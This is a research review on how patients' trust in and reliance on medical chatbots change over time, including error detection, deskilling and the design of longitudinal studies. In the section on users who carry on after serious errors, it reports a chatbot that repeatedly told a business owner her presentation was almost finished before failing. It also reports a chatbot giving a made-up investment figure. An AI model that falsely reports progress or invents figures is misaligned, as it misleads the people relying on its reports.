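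Brief use of a chatbot can have lasting effects. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) reports an experiment in which some patients could use a chatbot before an outpatient visit and lost access straight afterwards. Three to six months later, they used outpatient care about as much as patients who had not had access, but the chatbot's effect on their diagnostic tests persisted. The researchers suggest that patients may have kept consulting other AI tools, or that one exposure changed what they asked their doctors for. A questionnaire at the first visit could not have distinguished between these explanations.

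### How much a first measurement can predict

A first measurement has some predictive value. In Akbulut and colleagues' study, people who found it more acceptable to seek advice from chatbots before the study also tended to find it more acceptable afterwards. Each extra point of agreement at the start was associated with about 0.6 of an extra point at the end.

Measurements taken after the first session were less reliable for comparing chatbots. At that point, people who used either personalised chatbot were less willing to act on its advice than people who used the ordinary one. For the chatbot that used survey answers, this gap had shrunk by roughly half by the fifth session. A developer who tested that chatbot for only one day would have overestimated how much personalisation reduced people's willingness to act on its advice.

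Even on the first day, when the chatbot designed to remember earlier sessions had none to remember, people were less willing to follow it. Akbulut and colleagues think its instructions on how to personalise replies may explain this. The researchers were therefore measuring a first-day reaction to the chatbot's manner, not to its memory. The same could happen with a medical chatbot that builds up a patient's history over several months.

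People's opinions at one moment can also differ from how their behaviour is changing. Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change*, had people use three versions of an exercise-coaching chatbot over six weeks. Users often rated the version without empathy as more engaging and useful, but their intention to follow advice grew faster with the most empathetic version. Only 13 people completed the study, so the result justifies a larger study but is not reliable evidence about empathy.

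At Penda, the first month was also a poor guide to how much the tool would later reduce treatment errors. A first measurement seems useful for identifying who starts out sceptical, but a poor basis for judging how safe a system will be after months of use.

### Users who carry on after serious errors

Errors may not change how much people rely on AI at all. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied 51 daily chatbot users in the US, Germany and Singapore, using video diaries and interviews of about two hours each in their homes and offices.

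Many participants felt that AI made them more capable of shaping their own lives, and even serious errors barely changed how much these people used it. One business owner asked a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors, and it repeatedly told her that the work was almost finished. It failed ten hours before the meeting and she had to do the work herself, but she kept using it. A medical student who received a made-up figure when he asked for investment advice was unconcerned, saying, "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place."

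Beacock and colleagues conclude that models in which trust grows with good performance and shrinks with errors cannot explain this behaviour. They propose that people's appreciation of AI surges early, and that people then weigh what they gain against the consequences of a mistake. If they are right, asking people about trust every week could reveal little about what they will do.

The finding is weaker than it looks because the study recruited only daily users, which excluded anyone who had given up on chatbots after a bad error. Continued use also doesn't imply continued reliance, since the business owner might still use AI every day but never again leave it in charge of an urgent task. And patients may react more strongly to a missed brain bleed than a user would to a failed presentation.

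But if patients do behave like these users, observing reliance over time would be even more important, because nobody could count on patients to protect themselves by leaving a chatbot that makes mistakes. The finding undermines the use of trust questionnaires as a substitute for records of behaviour.

### Experience that teaches the wrong lesson

Individual users also see too few errors to learn how reliable a chatbot is. If it makes a serious error in 1% of visits, a user has an 82% chance (0.99²⁰) of seeing no serious errors in 20 visits. This assumes that errors occur independently and that users notice all of them.

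| Serious errors per visit | Users who see none in 20 visits | Users who see none in 100 visits | Errors among 10,000 users with 20 visits each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% | 90% | 200 |
| 1% | 82% | 37% | 2,000 |
| 5% | 36% | Under 1% | 10,000 |

Most people would encounter no errors whether a chatbot errs in 1% of visits or 0.1%. Twenty visits without an error rule out only error rates above about 14%, by the exact version of the rule of three. Those visits may also all have been about minor complaints, which are little evidence of how the chatbot would handle a sudden headache.

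Users also miss many errors, partly because, as Brodeur and colleagues point out, many urgent complaints resolve without treatment. This makes it hard to tell a good chatbot from a poor one. If 80% of complaints clear up whatever the patient does, a chatbot that gives good advice 95% of the time would seem to succeed in 99% of visits, and one that gives good advice 70% of the time would seem to succeed in 94%.

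These calculations give strong reason to doubt that trust will correct itself if people use a chatbot for long enough. Observing trust is still useful, because a safety team would want to know if trust rises during a run of lucky visits. But to judge whether the rise is justified, the team also needs the chatbot's error rate, which it can estimate only by pooling many people's visits.

### Trust that comes from the doctor or the company

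A patient may trust a chatbot because their doctor recommended it, regardless of how it has performed. Brodeur and colleagues cite research suggesting that patients' trust in medical AI comes from their relationships with clinicians. Similarly, video visits appeared to work particularly well for follow-up appointments, where patient and clinician already trusted each other, according to *Outpatient Video Visits During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, a survey study from the Netherlands. One of the people Goel and colleagues interviewed said that AI was just a machine and that their trust or distrust was in the company behind it.

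If trust comes from these sources, it is risky because it does not depend on the chatbot's performance. It could be high from the first day and stay high for years, which would make repeated questionnaires about the chatbot seem unnecessary. But an update could make the advice worse, and patients would trust the chatbot as much as before because their doctor had not changed. Goel and colleagues raise a related concern. The people they interviewed tended to judge an AI system early and then settle on a view of it, which could outlast the version they had judged.

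A clinic's good reputation does not automatically make patients trust its chatbot. The AMIE patients had reservations about the system's honesty even though they used it through their own clinic. Researchers could directly measure how much trust carries over by randomly assigning patients to hear about a chatbot from their own doctor or receive a standard message. They should also ask separately about trust in the chatbot, the doctor and the company, to tell which has changed.

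Using a chatbot may affect how much someone trusts other people. After five days, participants in Akbulut and colleagues' study were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking friends, acquaintances or experts. In two of the three groups, they had also become less comfortable asking people. Every group in the study used a chatbot, so the study cannot show that the chatbot caused this. If something similar happened in medicine, patients might gradually stop checking a chatbot's advice with a doctor.

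### Loss of skill

Reliance can also do harm that shows up only when the AI is absent. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes in detail a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, which followed 19 experienced doctors who perform colonoscopies (camera examinations of the bowel) at four centres in Poland. The centres had introduced software that detects possible growths during the examination, but the doctors still did some procedures without it.

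The researchers looked only at procedures done without AI. In the three months before the software arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 procedures. In the three months afterwards, they did so in 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The doctors may have become less attentive after getting used to the software's help. But the study compared two periods without randomising anyone, so a change in the mix of patients or some other trend could also explain the drop. The study also did not test chatbots. Looking for growths in a video is a different skill from taking a history, so the result does not show that doctors who use an LLM will become worse at diagnosis.

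The study matters to the argument about trust because it identifies a loss of skill that neither questionnaires nor records of AI use would reveal. A doctor could report the same trust in the software every month while slowly losing the ability to work without it. Patients might similarly become worse at judging for themselves when a symptom is urgent. To detect these changes, researchers have to test people without the AI from time to time.

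### Would health outcomes be enough?

Where researchers can measure health outcomes well, those outcomes should take priority over patients' trust in a chatbot. A health service could reasonably disregard trust as long as patients get better. If a long trial showed fewer deaths and no increase in missed emergencies, a low trust score would be no reason to withdraw the chatbot. A high trust score also wouldn't justify keeping a chatbot that harmed people.

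A trial may need 200,000 patients to detect a change in rare serious events, and by the time it ends, the developer will probably have replaced the model. Users' reliance on the model changes sooner and is easier to measure. In the invented brain-bleed example, the share of people who check reassuring advice fell from half to a tenth. A few hundred users would be enough to detect that fall, long before anyone could count the extra deaths.

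Reliance also affects how long a trial's result stays valid. If a three-month trial finds that a chatbot is safe among new users who check its advice, the result may no longer hold once they stop checking. A trial that followed the same people for several years would include the effects of this change in its health outcomes, but few developers or health services will wait that long.

Trust itself is worth measuring if it gives early warning of changes in reliance or helps explain them. Nobody has yet shown that it does so for medical chatbots, and the findings of Beacock and colleagues give reason to doubt it. A study could settle the question by measuring trust and reliance repeatedly and testing whether a rise in someone's trust one month predicts less checking the next.

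### A workable design

A study of trust over time should enrol people when they first use the chatbot, because a sample of existing users would leave out everyone who had already given up on it. Researchers could measure trust and reliance at the first use, weekly for a month and then monthly for a year, with an extra measurement after each update. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) followed chatbot users for four weeks because earlier research suggested that this was the minimum for detecting changes that speed up, level off or reverse.

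Researchers should ask people about particular decisions. Asking whether someone would stay at home with a sudden headache if the chatbot said it was harmless is more informative than asking whether they trust AI. Researchers should also ask what people did after their most recent chat and, with permission, compare the answers with medical records.

A comparison group without the chatbot would help separate the effects of using it from those of outside events, such as a scandal about AI in the news. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) randomly assigned 1,400 US adults to one of three chatbots or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal problems in 12 sessions over three weeks, and the researchers asked what they had done based on the advice. A medical study could use the same design but would have to run much longer.

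Planted errors, like those in the trial of physicians in Pakistan, could show whether people become worse at rejecting bad advice over time. Researchers cannot ethically give sick patients dangerous advice on purpose, but they can use practice cases. For example, 500 users could each judge ten written cases in the first month and ten different ones in the sixth, knowing that some of the advice will be wrong. If two cases in each set contained a planted error, this would be enough to detect a rise from 40% to 50% in the share of wrong advice that people accept. The researchers should randomise which cases each user sees first, so that neither month's cases are harder on average.

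Akbulut and colleagues tested people's gullibility by having an AI suggest impossible uses for a household object. They ran the test only once, after the last session, so they could not tell whether five days of use had made people more gullible.

Practice cases lack the fear and pain of a real illness, so researchers should also study errors that occur naturally. Doctors could review a sample of real conversations, contact any patient who had received dangerous advice, and track whether that person relied on the chatbot less afterwards. People with complicated illnesses probably encounter more errors, so the researchers would have to compare patients who had encountered an error with similar patients who had not.

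The same reviews would provide the pooled error data that individual users lack. With 10,000 users and 20 visits each, a 1% error rate would produce about 2,000 errors, enough to estimate the rate separately for headaches, rashes and medicines if doctors review a large enough sample of each. Researchers could then compare people's trust with the chatbot's record on the same task. Studies of clinicians should also include occasional sessions without the AI to check for loss of skill. Such studies are feasible, since Pedersen, Mori and colleagues ran a prospective trial on skill loss with doctors of different experience levels (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2026).

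The hardest part of measuring trust over time may be keeping track of people who stop using the chatbot. Suppose 60 of 100 users have a trust score of 0.8 and the other 40 have a score of 0.4, for an average of 0.64. If 30 of the less trusting users leave, the average rises to 0.74, and trust appears to have grown even though no one's score changed.

Losses on this scale are common. In the exercise-coaching study, 18 people dropped out and 13 finished. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with AI characters, and only 439 responded again about a year later. Of those, 108 had stopped using chatbots. The researchers kept them in the main analysis, counted their use as zero, and applied a statistical correction for the people who had not returned. Such corrections depend on assumptions about the missing people that nobody can fully check,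 so it is better to lose fewer participants.

People who stop using a system do not always distrust it. When use of the student coach became optional after four days, 11 of the 30 students continued daily and eight stopped. Those who used it less mostly said they were busy with academic work, and some stopped because they had reached their goals. A patient might likewise stop using a health chatbot because they recovered, got bad advice from it, or died. Researchers should therefore ask permission at the start to contact people who stop and to check their medical records.
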